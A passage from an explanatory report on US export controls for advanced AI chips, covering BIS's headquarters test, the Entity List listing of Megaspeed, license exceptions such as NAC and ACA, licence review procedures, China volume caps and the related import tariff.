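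The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) settled the matter in guidance published on 31 May 2026. BIS said the headquarters test still applied to 3A090.a chips because the test predated the AI Diffusion Rule. The non-enforcement policy covered only chips for customers not caught by that test. The guidance let "bona fide" data centre operators who otherwise complied with the EAR go on using, storing, servicing and disposing of chips already in place until further notice. Rosenbaum and Levitt noted that it did not define "bona fide".

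BIS presented this as a clarification of a requirement that had never lapsed. The Reuters reporter Freifeld (2026), in *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China*, described it as the department closing a potential loophole that it had created itself. An exporter that sold to a Chinese subsidiary in the meantime committed a violation under BIS's interpretation, but the sale was lawful if the loophole existed. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, wrote on social media that Chinese companies had very likely bought the chips "at scale". One unnamed industry source put the number in the hundreds of thousands, but Freifeld described the figure as unclear.

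### The Entity List

In addition to the headquarters test, which covers all of a country's companies, BIS keeps the Entity List, which names companies individually. A committee with members from the Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and Treasury departments decides whom to add. On 23 November 2026 BIS listed Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, citing a significant risk that they would divert advanced computing products. Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

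Suppliers already needed a licence to send AI chips to Megaspeed in Singapore, because of the five-country requirement. Megaspeed's listing extends the licence requirement to every item subject to the EAR and adds a presumption that BIS will refuse applications, according to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*. BIS judges other applications for the five countries case by case.

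McGuire objected that BIS had left "Footnote 4", a label that extends a listing to many foreign-made products, out of Megaspeed's listing. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of Nvidia's AI chips, so McGuire thought the listing would barely affect Megaspeed's ability to buy them. According to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*, a BIS spokesperson replied that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed was now unlawful, wherever the chip was made.

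BIS has clear authority over chips in 3A090, because the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing already makes them subject to the EAR worldwide. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* makes the same point. But a Taiwanese-made chip below the 3A090 thresholds may not be subject to the EAR if it is shipped directly to Megaspeed, in which case Megaspeed's listing does not affect it.

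The government can leave companies off the list for diplomatic reasons. *US adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist over Nvidia AI chip diversion probe*, a Head Topics rewrite of a Reuters report, says that BIS had added nobody since October 2025. It also says that BIS held back more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks, including DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. For AI chips, the delay matters more with intermediaries based outside China than with Chinese companies, because the headquarters test applies to Chinese companies anyway. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, more than a year before BIS listed the company.

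A listing traditionally covers the named company but not its separately incorporated subsidiaries. BIS tried to change this on 30 September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule, which extends the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, counting the stakes of several listed owners together. BIS suspended the rule for a year in November 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027.

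The suspension of the Affiliates Rule leaves a gap for listed companies that are not based in a D:5 country or Macau. Suppose a listed Singapore company with no Chinese parent sets up a subsidiary in Germany, which orders AI chips. Germany is not a controlled destination, the ultimate parent is in Singapore, and the Entity List does not name the subsidiary. The sale needs no licence unless the exporter has reason to know that the listed parent is behind it or that someone will pass the chips on unlawfully. The Affiliates Rule would require a licence because the parent is listed.

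### Four cases

Suppose a US manufacturer has orders for servers with Nvidia B200 chips from four buyers. None is on the Entity List, and none plans to rent computing power to restricted companies.

| Buyer | Destination | Headquarters | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up in Singapore with local owners | Controlled since 19 November 2026, and the buyer has no US parent | Singapore, so not restricted | Licence needed |
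| US cloud company's site in Malaysia | Controlled, but the US parent brings it within the exclusion | United States, so not restricted | No licence, if the exporter reports monthly |
| Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany | Not controlled | Ultimate parent in China, so restricted | Licence needed |
| German company with German owners | Not controlled | Germany, so not restricted | No licence |

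The Singapore start-up would not need a licence if it put the servers in Germany, even if it ran them from Singapore, because the destination requirement depends on where the chips are. The Chinese subsidiary would still need a licence if it moved, because the headquarters test applies everywhere outside the United States.

The answer for the US cloud company applies only while it keeps the servers. If it later sells them to a Malaysian partner with no US parent, the sale is a transfer within Malaysia and needs its own licence.

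If a Chinese group bought the German company, new servers would need a licence. The servers it already had would stay with the same company in the same building, so the headquarters test seems not to apply to them, although BIS might object if the new parent changed how they were used.

### Where ownership tests fail

The headquarters test depends on a company's address and its ultimate parent. Both are easy to establish for a subsidiary that bears its Chinese parent's name, but when a company is connected with China in another way, they are much harder to establish or lead to the wrong answer.

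A minority shareholder is not normally a parent. If a Chinese company owns 30 per cent of a German data centre business and German investors own the rest, the business is not a restricted company, even if the Chinese shareholder is its main customer and lender. Three unrelated Chinese companies could hold 30 per cent each without any of them being the parent. The Affiliates Rule, which BIS has suspended, would add such stakes together, but only if the owners were on the Entity List.

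Spin-offs are a different problem, because a company can lose its parent but keep the same staff, customers and business relationships. Megaspeed began as a spin-off from a Chinese gaming company. It and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures in Head Topics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*. That made it the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. If a company like this really no longer has a Chinese parent, it passes the headquarters test, however close it remains to its former parent in practice.

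Nominees, who hold shares on someone else's behalf, defeat the test by hiding a customer's real parent. The test still applies to that parent, but the exporter sees a local name in the company register. A customer owned by an individual can also fall outside the test without hiding anything. For example, a Singapore company owned by a private investor in Shanghai may have no parent company, and so none headquartered in China. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) advises exporters to trace their customers' "ultimate beneficial ownership", meaning the people who ultimately own or profit from those customers.

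BIS responded in November 2026 by requiring exporters to ask about control as well as ownership. Before supplying a foreign data centre, an exporter must find out how the operator checks its customers. The checks must cover whether persons located or headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country own or control a customer, directly or indirectly. That wording would cover the investor in Shanghai and a minority shareholder who can direct the business.

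Law firms differ on what happens if a data centre will not answer. A&O Shearman describe a refusal as a "red flag" that the exporter must resolve before going ahead. Holland & Knight go further, saying the exporter is presumed to know that the sale needs a licence.

These checks apply only under the new data centre control, which does not require an exporter to collect the same information when selling to a university or a trading company. The licence requirement itself still refers to headquarters and ultimate parents. Holland & Knight says BIS "appears" to be extending "ultimate parent" to include control, which leaves exporters unsure what to do about a customer with a Chinese controller but no Chinese parent. Exporters also cannot identify a nominee from a questionnaire if the nominee lies.

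A requirement that covers a whole country prevents much of this trouble. A buyer in Singapore cannot avoid needing a licence by hiding its owners, and BIS can investigate those owners when it reviews the application. The exclusion for US groups is then the weak point, because a foreign owner could try to put an American company at the top of the structure. The monthly reports must name each party's ultimate parent, so BIS might notice this, but only after the chips have shipped.

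### Why these five countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security justified its choice by the risk of diversion, which it called "higher-than-normal" in the rule's summary and "unacceptable" in the preamble. By July 2025 the administration was reportedly already drafting controls that would single out only Malaysia and Thailand, according to Mondaq's *Post-Recission*.

The case for the four Asian countries rests on known routes for supplying Chinese companies. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, described the countries as hubs for chips that were either bound for China or rented out to Chinese AI companies. In an interview in the Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, he pointed to Megaspeed in Singapore and to servers in Thailand on which, according to the White House, the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi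 K3 model. A licence requirement for shipments directly addresses smuggling, but renting computing power to a Chinese company was generally lawful before November 2026, and the new data centre control already covers it in every country.

Fedasiuk called Brazil "the outlier" and included it because it is a major computing hub and has looser rules on disclosing who runs a company. These are reasons to expect diversion there, but Fedasiuk, who does not follow the Brazilian market closely, cited no case of it.

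Singapore's share of Nvidia's sales is a poor guide to how many chips are in the country. Fedasiuk cited that share, nearly 20 per cent of revenue in 2025, as a sign of the scale of the activity. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong responded to such concerns by saying that most of these chips never enter Singapore, because suppliers send them straight to other countries. Sales to Singapore made up 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, but only 1 per cent of the chips were in use there, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Wong said the government knew exactly how data centres in Singapore used their chips.

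Wong's figures also show a limit of the new requirement, which applies to chips that go to Singapore. If a Singapore trading company orders chips for delivery to a country that is not on any list, the sale needs a licence only if the customer or the use triggers one.

Local companies object that the exclusion for US groups puts them at a disadvantage. Head Topics' *Singapore Assesses Impact of New US AI Chip Export Rules* describes a "two-tier" market in which Amazon, Microsoft and Google can keep expanding while local operators wait for licences. Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies in Singapore, expected new projects by companies with Chinese links to be delayed by months. In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*, Hendrichs said the rules also affect telecoms companies, research institutes and national AI projects, because they want to own their chips.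 Companies willing to rent from a US provider would be less affected. The exclusion is defensible if US groups are easier to supervise and punish, but it also steers customers towards American cloud companies.

Since 14 July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export high-performance US AI chips or move them through the country. BIS later put Malaysia on the list anyway, although it says it will consider the strength of a country's export controls when it judges applications.

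The choice of countries may also go out of date quickly, because smugglers can move to a country where chips arrive without a licence. Fedasiuk said other markets outside the rule might deserve attention. Fedasiuk did not see India as a transshipment problem so far, but thought the United States would need to watch how Indian data centres used their chips as the industry grew. BIS can respond by adding countries to the rule. It has also threatened import restrictions and a lower status under US export rules for governments that tolerate evasion.

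## When a notification or report is enough

Few license exceptions, which are standing permissions to export without a licence, are open to advanced AI chips. BIS's *Part 740*, the part of the EAR that contains them, allows only a short list for restricted companies and for the D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries where chips need a licence. Most of these have narrow purposes, such as sending equipment abroad for repair. The two that cover ordinary sales of processors are License Exception Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), for China and other D:5 countries, and License Exception Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA), for other destinations. An exporter must notify BIS before using NAC but not before using ACA.

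The November 2026 rule removed some exceptions, but neither Holland & Knight nor A&O Shearman lists NAC or ACA among them. The conditions described here were in force in December 2025. The rule has since amended part 740, so exporters should check them against the current text.

### Notified Advanced Computing

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created the Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) licence exception in October 2023, when it extended its controls to weaker chips. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes a "gray zone" of chips that stayed below the new density threshold but still undermined the rule's purpose. Exporters would have to notify BIS of these sales, and BIS might later require licences for them.

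NAC covers 3A090.b data centre chips, gaming and workstation cards in 3A090.a, and computers that contain either. It does not cover 3A090.a data centre chips or memory sold separately.

An exporter can use NAC for any D:5 country, for Macau and for restricted companies anywhere, but most other licence requirements based on the customer, the use or an embargo override it. An exporter therefore cannot use NAC to supply Russia, Iran or a Chinese company on the Entity List. The headquarters test is the main requirement that does not override NAC, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Japan can receive chips under it. The new data centre control allows no exceptions unless BIS provides otherwise, according to the National Law Review.

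The exporter files the notification through SNAP-R, BIS's online licensing system, at least 25 calendar days before shipping. It uses the licence application form, marks it "NAC" and supplies:

- the item's TPP, performance density and memory bandwidth;
- a data sheet or other evidence of how the manufacturer designed and marketed the item, in particular whether it is for data centres;
- all NAC and licence approvals for the same end user in the past 12 months;
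- whether the items will go into a computing cluster and, if so, the total TPP of all the chips in the finished cluster;
- whether only a company from the United States or a favoured country will use that cluster, for its own work, or whether others will, for example as cloud customers.

In the November 2024 version of *§ 740.8 Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)*, BIS asked for only three of these technical details: TPP, performance density and the data sheet. Those are enough to check whether the chip qualifies. By January 2025, BIS had added the other questions, whose answers also show what the buyer is building. The short instructions in BIS's *Notification Advance Computing (NAC) process available* list only the original three details, so an exporter who relied on them would miss the added questions.

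Each notification can name only one end user and one ultimate consignee, and cover at most six items. Distributors cannot be parties to it. This makes NAC a poor fit for consumer gaming cards, because manufacturers usually sell them through distributors and shops and do not know the final buyers. That may be one reason Nvidia made the slower RTX 4090 D for China.

BIS has 25 calendar days from the date SNAP-R registers the notification. There are four possible outcomes:

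- BIS tells the exporter during that period that the sale needs a licence.
- BIS does not contact the exporter, and on the 25th day its tracking system, STELA, shows a confirmation number. The exporter can ship.
- BIS does not contact the exporter, but STELA shows on the 25th day that it cannot use NAC.
- BIS returns the notification without action because it names more than one end user or ultimate consignee.

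An exporter that hears nothing still has to check STELA, because it needs the confirmation number for its export filing. The 25-day clock stops if government funding lapses, if a catastrophe such as extreme weather disrupts government services, or if the filing system fails for several days.

If BIS objects, the exporter has to apply for a licence or drop the sale. Section 740.8 does not specify the grounds for an objection. An objection may only delay a sale to a buyer in China, because some weaker chips qualify for case-by-case review, but it will usually end a sale to a buyer in another D:5 country, where BIS presumes denial.

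### A gaming card's route to Shanghai

Suppose an animation studio in Shanghai wants Nvidia RTX 4090 cards to render films. The card falls under 3A090.a because its TPP is 5,285, but it can qualify for NAC because it is a gaming card. The studio is not on the Entity List, and the exporter finds no other restriction on the customer or the use.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 January 2027 | The studio sends a written purchase order for 200 cards and says it may want 300 more |
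| 11 January | The exporter files a notification for 500 cards, and SNAP-R registers it the same day |
| 5 February | On the 25th day, STELA shows a confirmation number |
| 8 February | The exporter ships 200 cards |
| 7 June | The exporter ships the other 300 against a new purchase order, without a new notification |

The exporter can notify BIS of all 500 cards in January because the quantity and value may be based on estimates of future sales. BIS requires a purchase order for every shipment, but it requires a new notification only if the total would exceed the stated quantity or value. In the export filing, the exporter enters the confirmation number and the code C67. The government notice *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C67 ((NAC) (Notification required)) and C68 (NAC)* (2024) introduced this code.

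If the studio plans to link the cards in a cluster, the notification must give their combined TPP, which is 500 × 5,285 = 2,642,500. That equals the TPP of 167 H100s, which the studio could not buy under NAC. Gaming cards are harder to combine for training, but BIS would want to know why an animation studio needed so many.

If BIS objected on 29 January, the exporter would have to keep the cards and could apply for a licence. The RTX 4090 is well within the January 2026 rule's limits on TPP and memory bandwidth, so the application might qualify for case-by-case review. If BIS did not object but government funding lapsed for ten days during the waiting period, the exporter would not get its answer until 15 February.

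### How notification differs from licensing

NAC is closer to a quick licence than its name suggests. The exporter fills in a licence application, waits for BIS to answer and cannot ship without the number it issues. BIS's instructions refer to a notification being "approved". Through this process, the government learns the product, buyer and quantity in advance and can stop the sale.

But BIS does not have to decide whether each sale is a good idea. Under the regulation, it uses the technical information to determine whether the item qualifies. Unlike the licensing rules, the regulation sets no policy for weighing a sale's benefits and risks. It also sets no expiry date for a notification, so BIS might review a buyer once and receive no new filing for later shipments. In the Shanghai example, the studio could change its plans between February and June, and the exporter would not have to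 file again. But if the exporter learned of a prohibited use, it could not rely on NAC for the second shipment.

BIS sees even less after delivery. NAC covers exports and reexports, while ACA covers transfers within China. The studio could therefore sell its cards to another Chinese company without notifying BIS, as long as it had a written purchase order and the new buyer or use did not trigger another licence requirement. If the exporter knew of such a plan when it filed, it would have named the wrong end user, but the studio might have hidden the plan or decided to sell only later.

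BIS has wider powers that partly make up for this. It can suspend or revoke any license exception without notice. It can also stop a shipment at any stage and order the carrier to return or unload it at any port of call. These powers are most useful when BIS learns something new before the goods arrive.

BIS does not appear to publish figures on how many NAC notifications it receives or refuses. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether BIS uses the 25 days to screen buyers closely or confirms almost every filing.

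### Sales and factory deliveries without notification

BIS originally used the name NAC both for sales that needed a notification and for sales that did not. In April 2024 it moved the second group into a new exception, ACA (BIS, 2024). ACA covers the same products as NAC and also requires a written purchase order, but the exporter can ship without waiting for BIS. A seller can send RTX 4090 cards to an independent company in Saudi Arabia under ACA, but the same sale to a Chinese company's Saudi subsidiary requires a NAC notification.

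In November 2024, ACA covered exports only to D:1 and D:4 countries. By January 2025, BIS had extended it worldwide, except to Macau, D:5 countries and restricted companies. The wider scope matters for the five countries that BIS added in November 2026. A shop in Singapore can import RTX 4090 cards without a licence if the wider scope still applies, but needs one if BIS restored the 2024 scope when it rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. The National Law Review says most exceptions are unavailable for the five countries but several remain, and it does not say whether ACA is one of them.

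BIS can also tell an individual exporter to notify it before using any license exception, so it could require advance notice of one company's ACA sales but not of its competitors'.

Chips often pass through several countries before they reach a customer, and a licence requirement at each stop would slow production. BIS's *§ 740.28 License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM)* therefore lets a company send chips and related technology without a licence to a private firm that will develop or make advanced computing products, or store them before delivery. The final customers must be outside Macau and D:5 countries unless BIS has authorised otherwise. For example, a US company could send B200 chips to a factory in Malaysia that builds servers for a German customer.

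The recipient cannot be a restricted company or one that a non-US government owns outright or controls. Chips in 3A090.a qualify only if their designer is "approved" or "authorized" under the EAR. Holland & Knight says designers headquartered in Israel, among other places, cannot be "authorized" and so need "approved" status.

ACM requires no notification, but the exporter must have a system that counts the controlled items entering and leaving each facility, and must update the records at least every six months. BIS can use these records to trace missing chips, but a shipment diverted from a warehouse might not show up in them for up to six months.

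The AI Diffusion Rule introduced ACM, and BIS kept it when it rescinded the rest of the framework. It removed two other exceptions from the same rule:

- License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA) covered sales to companies in the most favoured countries, if they certified that they would meet certain conditions.
- License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP) covered smaller orders. WilmerHale puts the low-volume allowance at more than twice 12 million TPP, which is enough for over 1,500 H100s.

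Neither exception was much use while BIS was not enforcing the worldwide licence requirement. But a local start-up in Singapore has lost an allowance that would be useful under the new rule, and may now need a licence for a single server with H200 chips.

### Monthly reports on American companies' chips abroad

For shipments to US-headquartered groups in the five countries, a monthly report takes the place of a licence. The exporter files it, even if the American recipient knows more about how it will use the chips. The report is due by the first business day of the following month. According to the National Law Review, it must contain:

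- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents;
- the final destination and any additional end users;
- the classification, down to the paragraph of the ECCN;
- the product name and stock number;
- the TPP, quantity and transaction date.

BIS can use the reports to check customers' parent companies and to track how many chips each group is accumulating. The exclusion applies if either the ultimate consignee or the end user belongs to a US group. An American company might therefore receive chips that someone else will use, so the names of additional end users also matter.

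How soon BIS learns of a shipment depends on the shipment date. BIS should learn of a shipment made on 30 November 2026 by 1 December. An exporter that ships on 1 December has 34 days to report, until 4 January 2027. After receiving the report, BIS can investigate, penalise a violation or require a licence for the next order.

Exporters also risk a violation if they forget to report. The exclusion applies only if the exporter meets the reporting requirements, so BIS could argue that an unreported shipment needed a licence all along.

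### The report on recommender systems

The November 2026 rule also lets a chip supplier file a report instead of obtaining a licence under the data centre control if the data centre provides computing power to a restricted company only for a commercial recommender system, such as one that ranks products for an online shop. The exporter, reexporter or transferor must submit the report to BIS online. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the report covers the customer, the aggregate TPP provided and the supplier's checks.

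Neither Katten nor the National Law Review mentions a filing deadline or a waiting period. The exclusion depends on the report, so filing before shipping is safest. BIS can then check whether the amount of computing power is plausible for the stated purpose. If BIS sees an unacceptable risk that the chips will serve a prohibited use, it can tell the supplier that it needs a licence.

A supplier can report what its customer intends to run, but a data centre can switch the same chips to other work without moving them. BIS would need later checks to discover the change.

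The rule's explanatory preamble also leaves doubt about whether the report is enough for existing data centres. The regulation exempts recommender systems, and the Bureau of Industry and Security repeats this in its summary. But Katten points to a separate statement in the preamble that operators serving these systems may continue for 90 days and then need a licence. Ninety days from 19 November is 17 February 2027. The regulation should carry more weight than the preamble, but Katten advises companies to confirm that the exemption is available before relying on it.

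### Telling the recipient about later changes

Suppliers must also give a notice to their customers. It applies when they ship covered chips or servers without a BIS authorisation on or after 19 November 2026, even to countries where the sale needs no licence. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the supplier must tell the recipient two things:

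- The recipient will need a licence if it uses the items to provide more than 12 million aggregate TPP to restricted companies.
- Whoever uses or transfers the items for that purpose must obtain the licence.

Katten adds that the notice must be in writing and refer to BIS's guidance on checking customers. A German data centre that buys servers for local customers should therefore receive the notice even though its order requires no licence. If it later sells the servers, it becomes a supplier and must notify the buyer.

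The law firms do not mention any duty to send BIS a copy of the notice, so the agency does not learn from it where the chips are. The notice is mainly useful to BIS as evidence that the operator knew about the licence requirement. BIS can ask the supplier for it if a data centre later rents the chips to a Chinese company above the threshold.

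## Applying for a licence and how applications are judged

If no exception or exclusion covers a sale, the exporter has to apply for a licence. BIS then decides with three other departments whether the sale can go ahead. For chips bound for China, the result also depends on conditions that BIS set in January 2026, and on the Chinese government, which limits what its companies may import.

### From filing to decision

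The exporter applies through SNAP-R, the online system that also handles notifications. The application names everyone involved in the sale, classifies the items, gives their quantity and value, and describes what the end user will do with them. Exporters usually attach data sheets and documents about the customer.

Part 750 of the EAR and Executive Order 12981 (1995) set the timetable for reviewing applications. BIS has nine days to check an application and refer it to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, which then have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. A department that misses the deadline is treated as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee, whose chair comes from the Commerce Department. The chair hears the other departments but decides alone. A department that objects can appeal to more senior officials, who vote.

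| Step | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| BIS checks and refers the application | 9 | 9 |
| Departments make recommendations | 30 | 39 |
| Chair of the Operating Committee settles any disagreement | 14 | 53 |
| A department may appeal | 5 | 58 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy (assistant secretaries) votes | 11 | 69 |
| A department may appeal | 5 | 74 |
| Export Administration Review Board (cabinet secretaries) votes | 11 | 85 |
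| A department may appeal to the President | 5 | 90 |

An application should be decided or referred to the President within 90 calendar days. It can take much longer, because the 90 days exclude any time US officials spend checking the customer abroad or seeking assurances from a foreign government, and any delay the exporter has agreed to. The speed also depends on how many licensing officers BIS has.

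If BIS intends to refuse, it tells the exporter why and allows 20 days for a reply. The exporter can appeal to the Commerce Department against a final refusal. If BIS approves, the licence normally lasts four years and covers only the items, quantities, parties and uses that the exporter described. BIS can add conditions, such as a ban on resale, regular reports or access for inspectors. It can also change or revoke a licence without notice.

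The 2018 Act keeps individual applications confidential, so most public information about AI chip licences comes from company filings, testimony to Congress and leaks. There is less information about refusals than approvals.

### Where the reviewers start

The EAR set a review policy for each type of application. Under a presumption of approval, reviewers grant the licence unless they find a reason not to. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse it unless the exporter persuades them to make an exception, which rarely happens. In a case-by-case review, they weigh the sale with no presumption either way.

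| Sale | Starting point |
|---|---|
| Chip within the January 2026 limits, exported from the United States to an end user in China or Macau, with all conditions met | Case by case |
| The same chip sent to China or Macau from a third country | Presumption of denial |
| More powerful chip to China or Macau | Presumption of denial |
| Any controlled AI chip to another D:5 country, such as Russia or Iran | Presumption of denial |
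| Any controlled AI chip to a restricted company's subsidiary in another country, such as Japan | Presumption of denial |
| Controlled AI chip to a D:1 or D:4 country, such as Saudi Arabia, for a customer that is not restricted | Presumption of approval in most cases |
| Controlled AI chip to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, for a customer that is not restricted | Case by case |

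A listing on the Entity List can impose a stricter policy, as it did for Megaspeed in Singapore.

BIS will consider an application to send H200 chips to Tencent in Shenzhen, but presumes it will refuse an application to send them to a Tencent subsidiary in Singapore. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the restriction is meant to stop Chinese companies from routing orders through third countries. It is still hard to see why the chips would be more dangerous in Singapore, where US officials can inspect them more easily, than in Shenzhen.

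### Which chips qualify for China

The January 2026 rule opened case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Total DRAM bandwidth is how fast the processor exchanges data with its memory chips, whether they are in the same package or beside it. Morrison Foerster's list of the main effects of the November 2026 rule does not include a change to this policy.

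| Chip | TPP (limit 21,000) | Memory bandwidth in GB/s (limit 6,500) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Qualifies |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 | Qualifies |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Exceeds both limits |

The MI325X falls below the first limit of 21,000 by less than half a per cent, so BIS probably chose that figure to fit it. A chip that exceeds either limit is ineligible, so Nvidia could not make the B200 eligible just by giving it slower memory. Lowering a single specification had been enough to get the A800 and H800 past the 2022 test.

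Nvidia would also struggle to repeat its H20 strategy of designing a chip for China just inside the limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security's summary of the rule restricts the policy to chips already on sale in the United States when the rule came out. The regulation itself omits this cutoff, but it requires applicants to provide US sales figures and explain any change to the chip's specifications. It also ties export volume to US sales, so a chip with no US customers has an allowance of zero.

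### The conditions

An exporter that wants case-by-case review has to certify that it meets a list of conditions, or promise to do so before shipping. Otherwise the presumption of denial applies. The main conditions are:

- **US supply.** The exports will not delay any US customer's order for any of the exporter's advanced chips, and will not take up factory capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for US users.
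- **Volume.** Exports of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed 50 per cent of shipments to US customers for use in the United States.
- **Use.** The chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons purposes, and no company on the Entity List is involved in the deal or will get remote access.
- **Customer screening.** The recipient has procedures for checking who uses the chips remotely. The exporter describes these procedures to BIS, along with the site's physical security.
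- **Remote users.** The exporter lists any intended cloud customers that are in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or have a parent company there.
- **Testing.** An independent laboratory in the United States checks every shipment before it leaves.

The supply condition is hard to meet if read strictly. Nvidia (2026) told investors in its filing for the quarter to 26 July that it was "experiencing certain supply constraints" as it shipped its newer Blackwell and Rubin systems. TSMC makes the H200 and Blackwell chips with closely related processes. Nvidia could easily certify that selling H200s already in stock would take nothing from US customers, but certifying this for newly made chips would be harder. Nvidia restarted H200 production for China in March, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders*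 (2026). The rule sets out no method for BIS to check what TSMC would otherwise have made.

Cloud providers face two more conditions. Unless BIS agrees, they may not give the weights of a model trained on the chips to any user not named in the licence application. They also may not give a military user or a company on the Entity List remote access to "any algorithm trained on" the chips. Taken literally, the first condition would stop a Chinese cloud company from publishing such a model for anyone to download. The second would require it to keep the Chinese military from using a public chatbot trained on the chips, which it could hardly guarantee.

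BIS expected the rule to bring in about 100 more applications a year, each taking 17 minutes, for a total of 28.3 hours of added paperwork. Seventeen minutes seems far too low for an application that needs supply data, customer procedures and a list of remote users. Morgan Lewis advises companies to build systems that track US sales, factory schedules and the ratio of Chinese to American shipments.

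### How the volume cap works

The regulation measures the cap in aggregate TPP, the total computing power shipped. Suppose Nvidia has shipped one million H200s for use in the United States:

US total = 1,000,000 × 15,832 = 15.832 billion TPP

Limit for China and Macau = 50% × 15.832 billion = 7.916 billion TPP

Number of chips = 7.916 billion ÷ 15,832 = 500,000

Since all H200s have the same TPP, the limit on shipments to China is half the number of US chips. If that limit were 500,000 and Nvidia had already sent 300,000, it could send 200,000 more.

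The count runs from the chip's first commercial shipment in the United States to the date of the application. An older chip with large past sales therefore has a large allowance, even if Americans have mostly stopped buying it. H200s that Microsoft installs in Ireland do not count towards the US total, because they are not for use in the United States.

The cap applies to each product separately, so AMD's sales of the MI325X do not reduce Nvidia's allowance for the H200. The rule does not limit the combined computing power that China receives. BIS said the conditions were meant to keep China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. The 50 per cent cap keeps China behind the United States in purchases of each eligible chip, but China can add these chips to those it makes itself.

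### Testing in the United States

The laboratory must confirm the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, link speed and memory capacity. It may test a sample if it chooses the sample itself. It must be headquartered in the United States, not be controlled by a company from Macau or a D:5 country, and have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time, which suspends case-by-case review for its clients until they find another.

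Laboratory testing guards against an exporter shipping a better chip than the one on the licence. That risk is fairly small for a standard product such as the H200, and testing does not show who will use the chips in China.

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and without the rule Nvidia could ship it directly to China. But the laboratory must work in the United States, and case-by-case review covers only exports from the United States, so the chips have to enter the country first. At the border they incur a 25 per cent tariff, which President Trump imposed by proclamation on 14 January 2026, the day before BIS's rule took effect.

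The tariff applies to chips with performance "similar, but not identical" to the limits in the BIS rule, according to *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (Flanagan, Strosnider and colleagues, 2026). Importers do not pay it on chips for US data centres, research, start-ups, the public sector and several other domestic uses, so it falls mainly on chips passing through the US to other countries. If Nvidia imports 1,000 H200s with a customs value of $30,000 each, the tariff on the $30 million shipment is $7.5 million. Nvidia said it had not been able to pass any of the tariff's cost on to its Chinese customers.

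### From a revenue share to a tariff

The tariff replaced an earlier, legally weaker way for the government to take a share of the sales. In August 2025 Trump confirmed that Nvidia would pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China, according to Daily Sabah's *AI bellwether Nvidia still rides strong but shares retreat*. AMD agreed to the same terms for its MI308. In return, the companies would get the export licences the government had required since April.

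Lawyers objected that the 15 per cent share of revenue amounted to an export tax. The US Constitution says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State". In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because it depended on the value of the cargo rather than on the services the exporter used. The revenue share also depends on value. The 2018 Act raises a separate problem, because it forbids the government to charge a fee in connection with a licence application.

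The government could reply that the companies agreed to pay, but a payment is hardly voluntary if a company cannot sell without it. The objection to these payments may never reach a court, because a company that wants the licence has little reason to sue and an outsider would have trouble showing harm from the payment.

The arrangement raised little money. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in August 2025 that H20 revenue could reach $5 billion in the next quarter if political problems eased, according to Fortune (2025). Chinese regulators had by then questioned Nvidia about the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it. By late October, Nvidia had earned only about $50 million from H20 sales under the licences, according to Game Industry Library (2025), so a 15 per cent share would be about $7.5 million.

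On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the government would receive 25 per cent. The January tariff implemented the 25 per cent share as a tax on imports, which the Constitution allows. Its legal basis is section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the President restrict imports that threaten national security.

This is a much stronger basis, but the logic is awkward. The government justifies the tariff by saying that imported chips threaten national security, yet it exempts most chips that stay in the country and taxes those that leave. The chips that leave enter the country only because BIS's testing rule requires it. An opponent could argue that the tariff and the testing rule together make up an export tax. The government would answer that an importer owes the tariff when the chips arrive, wherever they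 go afterwards.

### What happened to the H200 licences

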